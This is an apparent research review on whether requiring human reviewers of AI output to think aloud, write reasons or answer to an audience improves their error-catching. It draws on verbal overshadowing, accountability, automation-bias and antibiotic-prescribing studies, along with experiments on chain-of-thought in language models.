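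Their claim about Level 2 also looks doubtful. According to the theory, translating thoughts into words can slow people down but should not make them fail. Yet Hertzum and Holmegaard describe work by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) in which people who verbalized solved fewer spatial problems than people who stayed silent, though they did equally well on verbal problems. Describing a face can similarly impair memory for it.

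The theory therefore seems right about the average effect but unreliable for predicting the effect on any particular task. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should always compare people who think aloud with a silent group instead of assuming the method is harmless. An organization could do the same by planting errors in a sample of work and having some reviewers think aloud while others stay silent.

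Office conditions could complicate the result. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes while a second task interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. Those thinking aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions. The effect of thinking aloud on how many codes they broke depended on whether a sound, a visual signal or both announced the interruption, but not on time pressure.

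### Finding faults aloud

None of these tasks required people to find a fault in someone else's work. Usability testing comes somewhat closer. Users think aloud while they try out a product, and an evaluator listens for signs of trouble. *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* summarizes ten online experiments that the research firm MeasuringU ran in 2022. Users who thought aloud took about 20% longer, and in most of the experiments they completed about as many tasks as silent users. The completion rate was 24% higher for silent users in one experiment and 23% higher for users who thought aloud in another. In such a test the evaluator detects the problems, so the closest equivalent in oversight would be a colleague who listens to the reviewer and notices what the reviewer missed.

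Even if proofreading aloud clearly helped people find errors, that would be weak evidence that thinking aloud does, because proofreaders are saying the words on the page, not their own thoughts.

Japanese train crews point at each thing they have to check, such as a signal, and call out its name and state. Nippon.com's *Pointing and Calling* traces the calls to instruction manuals of the 1910s and the pointing to the late 1920s. A safety manual for care facilities from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reports a 1994 experiment at the country's Railway Technical Research Institute. Participants pressed the wrong button 2.38% of the time when they neither pointed nor called, 1.0% when they only called, 0.75% when they only pointed and 0.38% when they did both.

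Calling alone thus removed 58% of the errors, and calling and pointing together removed 84%. The manual reports these results secondhand and does not state how many people took part or how much slower they were. The original experiment is probably the one in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996).

The result is hard to apply to narration because the errors were people's own slips in pressing buttons, not flaws they missed when reviewing other work. A railway call is also more like a checklist than like thinking aloud, because it has a fixed object and often fixed wording. A reviewer who thinks aloud may never mention the one item that matters.

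Later experiments examined how it works. *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four possible mechanisms: it may direct attention, have people check the same thing through several senses, keep them alert and stop them from acting too hastily. To test whether pointing directs attention, Haga had 20 students compare shapes that appeared briefly on a screen. Half of them pointed at each shape, and nobody was allowed to speak. Students who pointed moved their eyes to the first shape in 95.7% of trials, compared with 75.2% for the others, and kept them there longer.

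Accuracy was about the same in both groups, as Haga expected from such an easy task. In the last trial, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at one corner, which nobody had told the students to look for. Three of the ten students who pointed noticed the gap, as did two of the ten who did not point. These groups are too small to rule out a benefit, but most of the students who pointed missed the gap even though pointing had reliably drawn their eyes to the shapes. A reviewer could likewise read every line of a code change and miss a kind of bug they didn't expect.

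*Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names* (Mitobe and Higuchi, 2016) tested pointing in a task closer to review, in which 16 people decided whether a target drug name was among four names on a screen. Pointing reduced errors only when exactly one of the names resembled the target. This experiment also tested pointing without speech, and an overall error rate does not separate missed names from false alarms.

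### What to expect from a reviewer who narrates

Reviewers who are asked only to say what they are thinking will probably be no more accurate on average, and their reviews will take perhaps a fifth longer. These experiments don't show whether thinking aloud makes reviewers more likely to reject work, because they scored correct answers or completed tasks and did not measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately.

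Thinking aloud would give the supervisor an incomplete record of the review. Experts tend to perform practiced steps without conscious attention, so their narration may omit much of the checking. A report made afterward is worse. When Russo and colleagues showed students only their answers and asked what they had been thinking, the reports contained 25% to 74% fewer statements than thinking aloud had produced. Showing them the problem again produced more statements, but the students probably inferred some of these rather than remembering them.

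Confidence ratings, which many review forms ask for, can change performance, even though they seem less intrusive than narration. In Double and Birney's experiments, students who rated their confidence after each Raven's matrices problem did better than students who did not. Among older adults, the ratings helped those who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not, even after the researchers controlled for ability. The effect was weaker when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". It may therefore be safer to ask reviewers how likely an output is to be flawed than how confident they are in their verdict.

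## When does putting a judgment into words make it worse?

Thinking aloud leaves accuracy roughly unchanged on average, but describing something can make people worse at recognizing it, an effect psychologists call *verbal overshadowing*. Most of the evidence is about witnesses and faces, and much of the debate is about whether describing a face makes witnesses less able to recognize it or only more reluctant to pick anyone out. Similarly, if reviewers catch fewer errors when they write down their reasons, they may be less able to spot errors or only more reluctant to report them.

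### Describing a bank robber

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, some participants spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. They all then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, with the option of saying he was not there. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes report in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* that 64% of the control group picked the robber, compared with 39% of those who had described him. This gap of 25 percentage points is the "25%" that later papers quote. The result was surprising because trying to remember something usually makes it easier to remember later.

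Follow-up studies had mixed results, and a 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham found much smaller effects than the original ones. Psychologists then organized a large replication, with methods registered in advance, and published it as *Registered Replication Report* (2014).

The project became two studies because of a mistake in the first protocol, which reversed the original order by having participants describe the robber straight after the video, before the 20-minute filler task. In *Turning the Lens* (2014), Schooler recalls that he checked the protocol and didn't notice the mistake. The organizers added a second round with the original order before they analyzed any results.

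| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| When participants described the robber | Straight after the video | 20 minutes later, just before the lineup |
| Control group who picked the robber | 55% | 54% |
| Describers who picked the robber | 51% | 38% |
| Pooled difference, in percentage points | −4.0 | −16.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | −7.2 to −0.9 | −20.5 to −12.1 |
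| Difference in the closest 1990 experiment | −22 | −25 |

So the effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing. The two rounds can't show which interval matters, because the second round both lengthened the time between the video and the description and shortened the time between the description and the lineup.

The first round also shows how easily a single study could miss a small effect. Ten of the 31 laboratories found that describers did better, and every laboratory's confidence interval included zero. Zwaan (2014), whose laboratory took part, had expected the replication to fail and found no effect in his own data, but the pooled results changed his mind. An organization that tested a written-reasons rule on a few dozen reviewers could miss a small effect just as easily.

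### Lost memory or more caution?

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler proposed that the description becomes a second, poorer memory of the face. The witness then compares the photographs with the words "dark hair, moustache" rather than with what they saw. Alternatively, describing a face may lead people to examine it feature by feature, and they may keep doing so at the lineup, where this works less well. In that case the original memory would be intact, and the harm should fade as the habit wears off.

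Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that describing a face makes witnesses realize how hard the task is, so they need stronger evidence before they will choose anyone. This change of criterion could lower the share of witnesses who pick the robber even if their memory is unharmed.

The original study and its replications can't rule this out because the robber was in every lineup. As Mickes and Wixted point out in *On the applied implications of the "Verbal Overshadowing Effect"*, they measured the hit rate but not the false alarm rate. Clare and Lewandowsky included lineups without the robber. Describing him reduced correct identifications from 80% to 63%, but it also reduced the share of witnesses who picked somebody when he was absent from 77% to 48%. Mickes and Wixted calculate that the ratio of correct to false identifications of a suspect rose from about 6 to about 8. An identification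 was therefore better evidence when the witness had described the robber, even though those witnesses missed him more often.

Wilson and colleagues repeated the robbery experiment four times, recruiting nearly 4,000 people in total. Two of the experiments used lineups. The other two showed each witness a single photograph, of either the robber or an innocent man, and asked whether it was the robber. This is close to a reviewer's decision about whether a single output is flawed. The values in the last two rows come from the formulas for d' and c.

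| One photograph | Early, no description | Early, description | Late, no description | Late, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 65% | 57% | 68% | 43% |
| False identifications | 29% | 18% | 25% | 17% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Criterion, c | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Witnesses who described the robber became more cautious whether they did so straight after the video or 20 minutes later, but only those who waited became worse at telling him from an innocent man. Among those who described him straight away, d', a measure of this ability, rose slightly, which could easily be chance. The lineup experiments gave the same result, with a reliable loss of discrimination only after the delay.

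In the late condition, correct identifications fell by 25 percentage points. If only the criterion had changed, they would have fallen by about 18 points, to 50%. The loss of sensitivity accounts for the other 7. In an experiment that showed witnesses only the robber, the whole 25-point drop would have looked like damage to memory.

The same could happen with planted errors. If reviewers catch fewer flaws after writing reasons, it might be mostly because they have become more reluctant to flag anything, and telling them to flag more readily could reverse the drop. The shift here was toward fewer flags, the opposite of the worry that writing reasons makes overseers reject more.

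Caution can't be the whole explanation. One of the 1990 experiments had no "not present" option, so participants had to choose a photograph, and those who had described the face still made more mistakes. Schooler warns that this experiment differed from the others in several ways, such as using photographs instead of a video.

The remaining evidence does not clearly favor either of the other explanations. Wilson and colleagues found that late descriptions contained fewer words that could distinguish the robber from the other men in the lineup. When people who had never seen the video read the descriptions, 14% of those given an early one picked the robber out of eight photographs, compared with 3% of those given a late one. Witnesses who relied on their own vague late descriptions would do worse, as the idea of a second, verbal memory predicts. But Finger and Pezdek (1999) found that a delay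 between describing a face and seeing the lineup weakened the effect, which fits the idea of a habit that wears off.

Guessing would have been right about 13% of the time, so even the early descriptions were almost useless to a stranger. The witnesses who wrote them could recognize the robber far more often than that. Written reasons may similarly leave out most of what a reviewer's judgment is based on.

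### Insight, taste and analogy

Researchers have reported similar harm in memory for colors, tastes, music and maps, and in some kinds of reasoning. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that talking interfered with solving insight problems, in which the solver typically has to drop a mistaken assumption before the answer becomes obvious. Talking did not interfere with solving logical problems, as Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*.

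In the best-known study of preferences, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students rate strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of experts. A student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has not obviously made a mistake, so the study is better evidence that giving reasons changes judgments than that it worsens them. Wilson and LaFleur (1995) used a clearer standard by asking people to predict their own behavior. Analyzing their reasons made people less accurate and more confident.

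Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) tested a task closer to review in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*. Students read pairs of stories and rated how well they matched, from 1 to 5. In one story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A good analogy was a story about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbor and gets a promise of peace in return. A superficial match also had a hunter and a bird, this time an eagle, but the hunter broke his promise and shot her.

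Before rating each pair, some students wrote down their reasons, some wrote out the first story from memory, and some did a crossword. In the second experiment, which had 128 participants, a fourth group rated each pair immediately. Students who gave reasons rated good analogies at 3.9 on average, about the same as everyone else. But they rated superficial matches at 3.5, compared with 2.8 in the crossword group and 3.0 in the group that rated immediately. The gap between good and superficial matches was 0.4 points for students who gave reasons and 1.1 for those who did the crossword.

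The written reasons suggest why. Students listed about eight times as many similarities as differences. They mostly compared single events, such as an attack in each story. When they did claim that the plots shared a deeper structure, they gave details only 19% of the time, and a third of those claims were about pairs that shared no such structure. A reviewer who has to say how an output meets its specification could similarly list the points that match and overlook the one that matters.

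This evidence is weaker than the evidence on faces. The loss of discrimination was small, and in the first experiment, with 72 students, it was not statistically significant. The general rise in ratings was larger and appeared in both experiments. Students who only recalled the first story also gave somewhat higher ratings, so part of the rise may come from writing about the material at all. Describing a face made witnesses less willing to declare a match, but giving reasons raised these students' ratings, so articulation does not always shift the criterion in the same direction.

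Schooler writes that his results on insight problems, analogy, music and maps became harder to get over time, which is a reason for caution about this wider family of effects. None of them has had a replication on the scale of the robbery study. Small early samples that happened to overstate the effects would explain the decline, though Schooler suspects something stranger is involved.

In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that thinking about reasons before deciding made judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one, by an objective measure in both cases. This supports an explanation that Sieck and colleagues also give: articulation helps when the information that matters is easy to put into words, but when it isn't, people write about what they can describe and then give it too much weight.

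### Do AI models show the same effect?

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning in words hurts AI models on the same tasks where it hurts people. They adapted six tasks from psychology and compared direct answers with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting consistently made performance worse on three of the tasks.

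The first used artificial grammars, hidden rules for making strings of letters. A model saw 15 valid strings and judged whether a new one followed the same rules. The invalid strings were valid ones with a single letter changed, so the task resembles finding a planted error. Chain-of-thought lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 8.0 for Claude 3 Opus and 6.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and did not reliably change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's headline drop of 36.3 points is less informative because it compares two different models, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons.

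In the face task, models had to find the same person among five images of people who all fitted the same verbal description. All six models did worse with chain-of-thought, though one model's drop could be due to chance. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was nearly perfect without reasoning, lost only 3 points.

The vehicle task was based on the experiments in which explaining a category made students overlook its exceptions. Models had to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the license plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, its score stalled at about eight out of ten, the score for following the rule and missing both exceptions. The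 harm disappeared when the prompt told models to match license plates. This suggests a prompt can prevent the problem if its author already knows which detail matters.

The other three tasks did not produce consistent harm:

| Task that verbal thinking makes harder for people | Effect of chain-of-thought on models |
|---|---|
| Spotting that two statements contradict each other | Mixed: GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94% on one dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68% |
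| Estimating how high to fill an empty cup so that, when it is tilted, the water reaches the rim at the same angle as in a second cup | No reliable difference |
| Choosing the best of four apartments from many facts | Mostly better, though Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer |

Liu and colleagues suggest that models avoid the harm when their limits differ from people's. A person choosing an apartment can't hold dozens of facts in mind, but a model has them all in its prompt and can add them up. They concede that they may have removed the harm by changing the tasks to suit models.

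These models are now old, and reasoning before answering has become standard, but studies of newer models still find tasks where it makes performance worse. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did worse on a palindrome task with its reasoning mode on, while reasoning made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on character-level tasks. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended reasoning helped with some kinds of commonsense questions and hurt with others, such as trick questions about physics, where a model's first answer was sometimes right.

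*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Models failed more often when they deliberated at length. Limiting the length of deliberation helped, which suggests that hard questions prompting more deliberation is not the whole explanation. Models often worked backward from the answer options to justify one of them, and they resisted wrong options better when they had to reason to a conclusion before matching it to an option. A reviewer is in a similar position because it starts with someone else's answer.

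On logical tasks, by contrast, reasoning seems to help. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 percentage points on logical reasoning questions but by only 0.2 points on reading comprehension.

The parallel with human intuition has limits, however. Apsel and Jones (2026) reasoned that if deliberation disrupts learned statistical patterns, as in the grammar task, it should also weaken the associations behind stereotypes. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, they report that reasoning weakened these associations in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. But reasoning did not weaken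 associations unrelated to social groups, so it does not seem to suppress learned patterns in general.

None of these newer studies reran the grammar, face or vehicle tasks, so they can't show whether current models still fail in those ways. Comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning are also less clear-cut than they look. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models told to give only an answer often still work through the problem in their visible response, especially on open-ended questions.

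### Which reviews resemble these tasks?

None of the experiments above had a person or a model review AI output, so the claim that overshadowing affects such reviews is an inference. The inference is weakest for checking a step in a proof, because the step and the rule that should justify it are already in words or symbols, and stating the rule leaves little out. The results on logical problems and analytic judgments suggest that putting the reasoning into words would do no harm here and might help.

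Judging style is more like rating jam. A reader may sense that a paragraph is slightly condescending but find it easier to write that the sentences are too long. If the written complaint then replaces the first impression, the reader could reject a good paragraph because its sentences are long and accept a condescending one because they are short. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as good style, so an experimenter would need an agreed standard before calling either verdict an error.

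Images are the most obvious parallel, but witnesses had to rely on memory, whereas a radiologist checking an AI-written report can look at the scan again. That should limit the harm from a poor verbal memory, though not the harm from examining the scan feature by feature. A model that checks images by first describing them may also leave the flaw out of its description. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers taught models made-up names for visual concepts such as shapes. The models drew the concepts accurately but were much worse at describing them. One model, Janus-Pro, described them with about 23% accuracy at best.

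An expert's sense that something is wrong may suffer most from being put into words. An experienced engineer might distrust a code change because it resembles others that went wrong, without being able to say how. If the review form requires a reason for every objection, the engineer may let the change through, just as witnesses who had described the robber became less willing to identify him. Melcher and Schooler (1996) found that overshadowing in memory for wine depended on people's verbal as well as perceptual expertise, so experts with precise terms for what they notice may lose less.

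To test this, researchers could have reviewers record a quick verdict before they write anything and a second verdict afterward, on a mix of sound outputs and outputs with planted errors. A fall in d' between the two verdicts would be evidence of overshadowing. Until someone runs such a test, an organization could at least let reviewers flag an output for a second person to check without giving a reason.

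## Does having to justify a decision make it more accurate?

People who described a robber or analyzed a jam were writing for nobody in particular, whereas a reviewer at work usually writes for a manager, an auditor or a colleague who may disagree. Knowing that this person will read the explanation could make the reviewer more careful, apart from any effect of the writing itself. Psychologists call this pressure *accountability*.

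### Answering to someone

In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock defined accountability as the expectation, stated or not, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. By this definition, a reviewer who fills in a "reasons" box that they expect nobody to read is articulating their reasoning without being accountable. Reviewers can also be accountable without writing down their reasons. If they know that a colleague will ask about one review in twenty, they are accountable for all of them.

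People can be held accountable for the outcome of a decision or for the process behind it. A reviewer accountable for outcomes is judged by whether the approved code runs without trouble, while one accountable for process has to show how they checked it. When flaws are rare, outcomes are a poor measure of how well someone reviews. If 1% of outputs are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time.

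Earlier studies usually found that outcome accountability had harmful side effects and process accountability had benefits on a range of tasks, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). But most of those studies compared the two kinds with each other, so the apparent benefits of process accountability may only reflect harm from outcome accountability. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability did not improve accuracy. It improved the match between people's confidence and their results in one experiment, and helped them tell cases apart in another. It also led people to consider irrelevant information more often.

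### The right audience at the right time

In a 2017 interview in Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The form that helps is what he and his colleagues call "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People must know before they decide that they will answer for the decision, and they must respect the audience but not know its views. They should also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock's review adds that the audience should be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

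These conditions matter because they rule out easier ways to prepare. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can agree with it, and someone already committed to a position can defend it. When neither is possible, the best preparation is to anticipate a critic's objections, which in a review means looking for faults.

Having to justify a judgment can make it more accurate if people know about the requirement before they see the evidence. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence about a defendant in a criminal case and judged his guilt. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Telling them before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment prevented this mistake. Telling them afterward did not, because they had already read the evidence carelessly and could not correct for that by thinking harder about it.

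An unknown audience is hard to arrange at work. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) objects that people usually know whom they answer to, such as a manager or the voters. An engineer generally knows whether the manager wants a change released by Friday. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountable managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasize the information their audience finds acceptable over the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department may favor numbers, while the creative department may favor personal judgment. A reviewer who answers to a product team and one who answers to a security team could therefore carefully justify different verdicts on the same code.

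### Two experiments that disagree

Two experiments asked people to justify their answers and reached opposite results. The first, *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020), gave 1,748 people in the UK four short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks what place you are in after you pass the person in second place in a race. Many people say first, but the answer is second.

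The researchers randomly assigned people to seven conditions. One group wrote at least one sentence justifying each answer and submitted it with the answer. Another saw a timer and a request to think for at least 20 seconds. A third took a short training in which they answered trick questions, read why the tempting answers were wrong and summarized what they had learned. Of the two control groups, one only took the test, and the other first wrote four sentences describing an object, to control for any effect of writing itself.

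| Condition | Average time on the four questions | Gain over the control group that wrote, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 75 seconds | No reliable difference |
| Neutral writing first | 77 seconds | (comparison group) |
| Request to wait 20 seconds per question | 91 seconds | No reliable difference |
| Recalling a time when careful reasoning paid off | 72 seconds | No reliable difference |
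| Justifying each answer | 250 seconds | 0.40 |
| Training | 82 seconds | 0.45 |
| Training and justifying | 221 seconds | 0.47 |

Justifying decisions raised scores by roughly half a question out of four. The gain was slightly larger, at 0.47 standard deviations, when compared with the group that only took the test. Adding justification to the training produced no clear further gain.

The waiting condition was a weak test of extra time, so the results don't establish that justifying works and extra time does not. People could submit an answer before the 20 seconds were up, and 45% did so at least once. As a group, they spent only 14 seconds longer on the test than the controls who wrote first, while those who justified their answers spent nearly three minutes longer. The trained group is more informative, because its members scored about as well as the justifiers in a third of the time.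 But they had just practiced on similar questions, so this comparison doesn't settle whether an untrained person would do as well with three extra minutes to think silently.

The test also could not measure false alarms, because all four questions contained a trap. Anything that made people distrust their first answer would tend to raise their scores, though they still had to work out the right one.

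Isler and Yilmaz followed this up in 2023 with a larger comparison of techniques in 3,667 people. They again recommended justification as a way to prompt reflection, and again found that a brief delay did not work. This is encouraging, though both were among the three researchers on the original study.

Hoffmann and colleagues used a much longer task. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They made 250 estimates in training and saw the correct value after each one. In 20 of those trials, chosen at random, one group then had to explain the estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. The better another person could reproduce it, the higher the explainer's chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group divided its estimates into the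 amounts that each feature contributed, and a third did neither.

The features combined in a complicated way, so people did best if they remembered similar bugs. The researchers expected justification to push people toward a simple rule and make them less accurate. In a second experiment, with 110 people in Basel, they used a simple sum of the four features, with weights of four, three, two and one, and expected justification to help.

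Neither prediction came true. When people later judged new bugs without having to justify their estimates, the average error in the first experiment was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale for those who had justified their earlier estimates and 5.5 for the control group. In the second experiment, the averages were 6.2 and 5.8. The justification group did slightly worse both times, but differences this small could easily arise by chance. In the second experiment, the test results were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it helped. Having to justify estimates also didn't change which strategy people used.

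People did become slightly less confident right after writing a justification, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment. This drop in confidence would help a reviewer only if it occurred mainly for mistaken judgments.

### Why the results might differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is how often people had to justify their answers. Isler and colleagues' participants justified every answer, while Hoffmann and colleagues' participants justified 8% of their training estimates and none of their later ones. But Hoffmann and colleagues' participants could not predict which estimates they would have to explain, so if expecting to explain makes people think harder, they had a reason to think harder in all 250 trials. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit from accountability than against a benefit from articulation.

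The timing of the explanation is a better candidate. Someone who gets stuck while explaining why passing the runner in second place puts them in first can change the answer before submitting it. In the toxicity task, the explanation came after the estimate, so it could only influence later estimates. Still, *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) found no difference between explaining during and after a choice. Participants repeatedly chose between versions of a photograph with slight defects, such as blur or a color cast. These choices had no correct answer, so the study measured whether people's preferences were consistent, which is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

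The tasks differed too. The trick questions are verbal, and a person can find the mistake by stating the reasoning. Estimating toxicity depends partly on practice and memory, and many of the justifications mentioned only superficial features. McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons helps on analytic tasks and hurts on intuitive ones, which would predict a gain on the trick questions. Their finding does not explain why the simple sum in Basel, which is also analytic, showed no gain.

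Motivation may explain that. Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accurate estimates and showed them their errors 250 times, so the control group already had reason to be careful. Isler and colleagues paid people for following the instructions, whether or not their answers were right. Having to justify an answer could make more difference to someone clicking through an online survey than to someone who is already trying. If so, professional reviewers might gain less than these experiments suggest, unless they have become just as casual about approving AI output.

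Justifications can probably improve a decision if people write them while they can still change it and if putting the reasoning into words can expose the relevant mistake. Both conditions hold when a reviewer must explain each step of a calculation before approving it, rather than adding a comment afterward.

### Overreliance on automation

Neither experiment involved a machine's advice. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people rely on an automated aid that is usually right. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid despite better evidence against it. A code reviewer makes an omission error by approving faulty code because an automated check passed it, and a commission error by accepting the check's suggested fix despite evidence that it is harmful.

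In *Automation*, Skitka measured how common these errors are. In a simulated flight task, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges could not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave false instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions.

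In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such errors. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds than students who were not. This is among the most relevant evidence for AI oversight, because the task was to notice when a generally reliable machine was wrong. However, the experiment tested the effect of expecting to be held accountable, so it does not show that writing reasons would have the same effect.

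Reducing overreliance also does not necessarily improve judgment. In Skitka's earlier experiment, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled properly, and about 6 fewer on the others. Students who ignored the aid completely would have avoided nearly all the errors it caused but done worse overall.

The result with students did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's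 instruction may add little. The same could be true of engineers whose names are on every change they approve.

Wilkins tested whether expecting an interview affects people's decisions when no authority figure is in the room. He told half of his 40 participants to expect an interview and the other half that he was not collecting data, then had them all play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores. The sample is small, and people who think nobody is collecting data may not try, so the study is weak evidence of what an interview would add to ordinary supervision.

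### A reason for every antibiotic

The best field evidence comes from medicine. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics do not help. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran an 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some practices, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an illness saw a prompt to type a reason, which would appear in the patient's record as a justification note. If the clinician left the prompt blank, the note would read "no justification given". If the clinician canceled the order, no note was added.

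In the practices with this prompt, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because every clinician had been trained on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. The prompt therefore accounts for a fall of about 7 percentage points, which is still substantial. Monthly emails that ranked clinicians against their best-performing colleagues reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 5 points more than in the control practices. A prompt that only suggested other treatments had an effect of about the same size, but that result was not statistically reliable.

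A smaller pilot trial shows how misleading the figures would be without a control group. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate of such prescriptions fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, nearly the same drop as in the main trial, but none of the three interventions had a significant effect on it.

The benefit in the main trial did not last after researchers switched the prompts off. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that over the next 12 months, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, and the remaining difference was no longer significant. (The end-of-trial rates given here are slightly higher than those in the original report.) Only the clinicians who had received the comparison emails still did significantly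 better than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed the missing prompts, and that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials with children, also found the most consistent reductions when programs included accountability and performance feedback, a category that covers much more than written reasons.

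The trial shows that requiring a reason can change what busy professionals do. It is weaker evidence that the requirement improves their judgment, because the main measure covered only illnesses for which an antibiotic is the wrong choice. A clinician who became reluctant to prescribe antibiotics to anyone would have scored very well.

### When only one choice needs a reason

The clinicians also had to give a reason only if they prescribed an antibiotic. Sending the patient home without one took no typing and left no awkward note in the record. The prompt may have made clinicians think, but it also made prescribing more burdensome, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Inappropriate prescribing returned after the prompts ended, as one would expect if the burden caused much of the earlier reduction.

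Here the effort of explaining a decision had a useful effect. In AI oversight it could easily discourage people from correcting errors, because an organization that trusts its system may ask for an explanation only from people who override it, which makes deferring to the system easier.

Suppose a missed flaw adds 90 minutes of later work and a false alarm adds 10 minutes. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an output is flawed. Accepting the output adds 90p minutes on average, and rejecting it adds 10(1 − p). The reviewer should reject when accepting would add more time, which happens when p is above 10%. If a written reason takes 5 minutes, it adds that time to whichever choice requires it.

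| When the reviewer must write a reason | Average cost of accepting, in minutes | Average cost of rejecting, in minutes | Reject when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90p | 10(1 − p) | 10% |
| Only when rejecting | 90p | 10(1 − p) + 5 | 15% |
| Only when accepting | 90p + 5 | 10(1 − p) | 5% |
| Always | 90p + 5 | 10(1 − p) + 5 | 10% |

If only rejections need a reason, a reviewer who thinks an output has a 12% chance of a flaw will let it through. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) rises and sensitivity (d') stays the same. The real shift is probably larger, because the reviewer spends 5 minutes writing the reason now, while somebody else usually loses the 90 minutes to a missed flaw later. If the reviewer personally loses only a third of those 90 minutes, this rule raises the threshold for rejection from a 25% chance of a flaw to 37.5%.

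Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when they decide on bail. The law made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason of just a few words. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that bail decisions changed significantly at first, but that judges drifted back toward their old habits. Having to give a reason evidently did not make them defer for long. The law changed several things at once, so her results don't isolate the effect of requiring reasons, and requiring a longer explanation might have made judges follow the score more closely.

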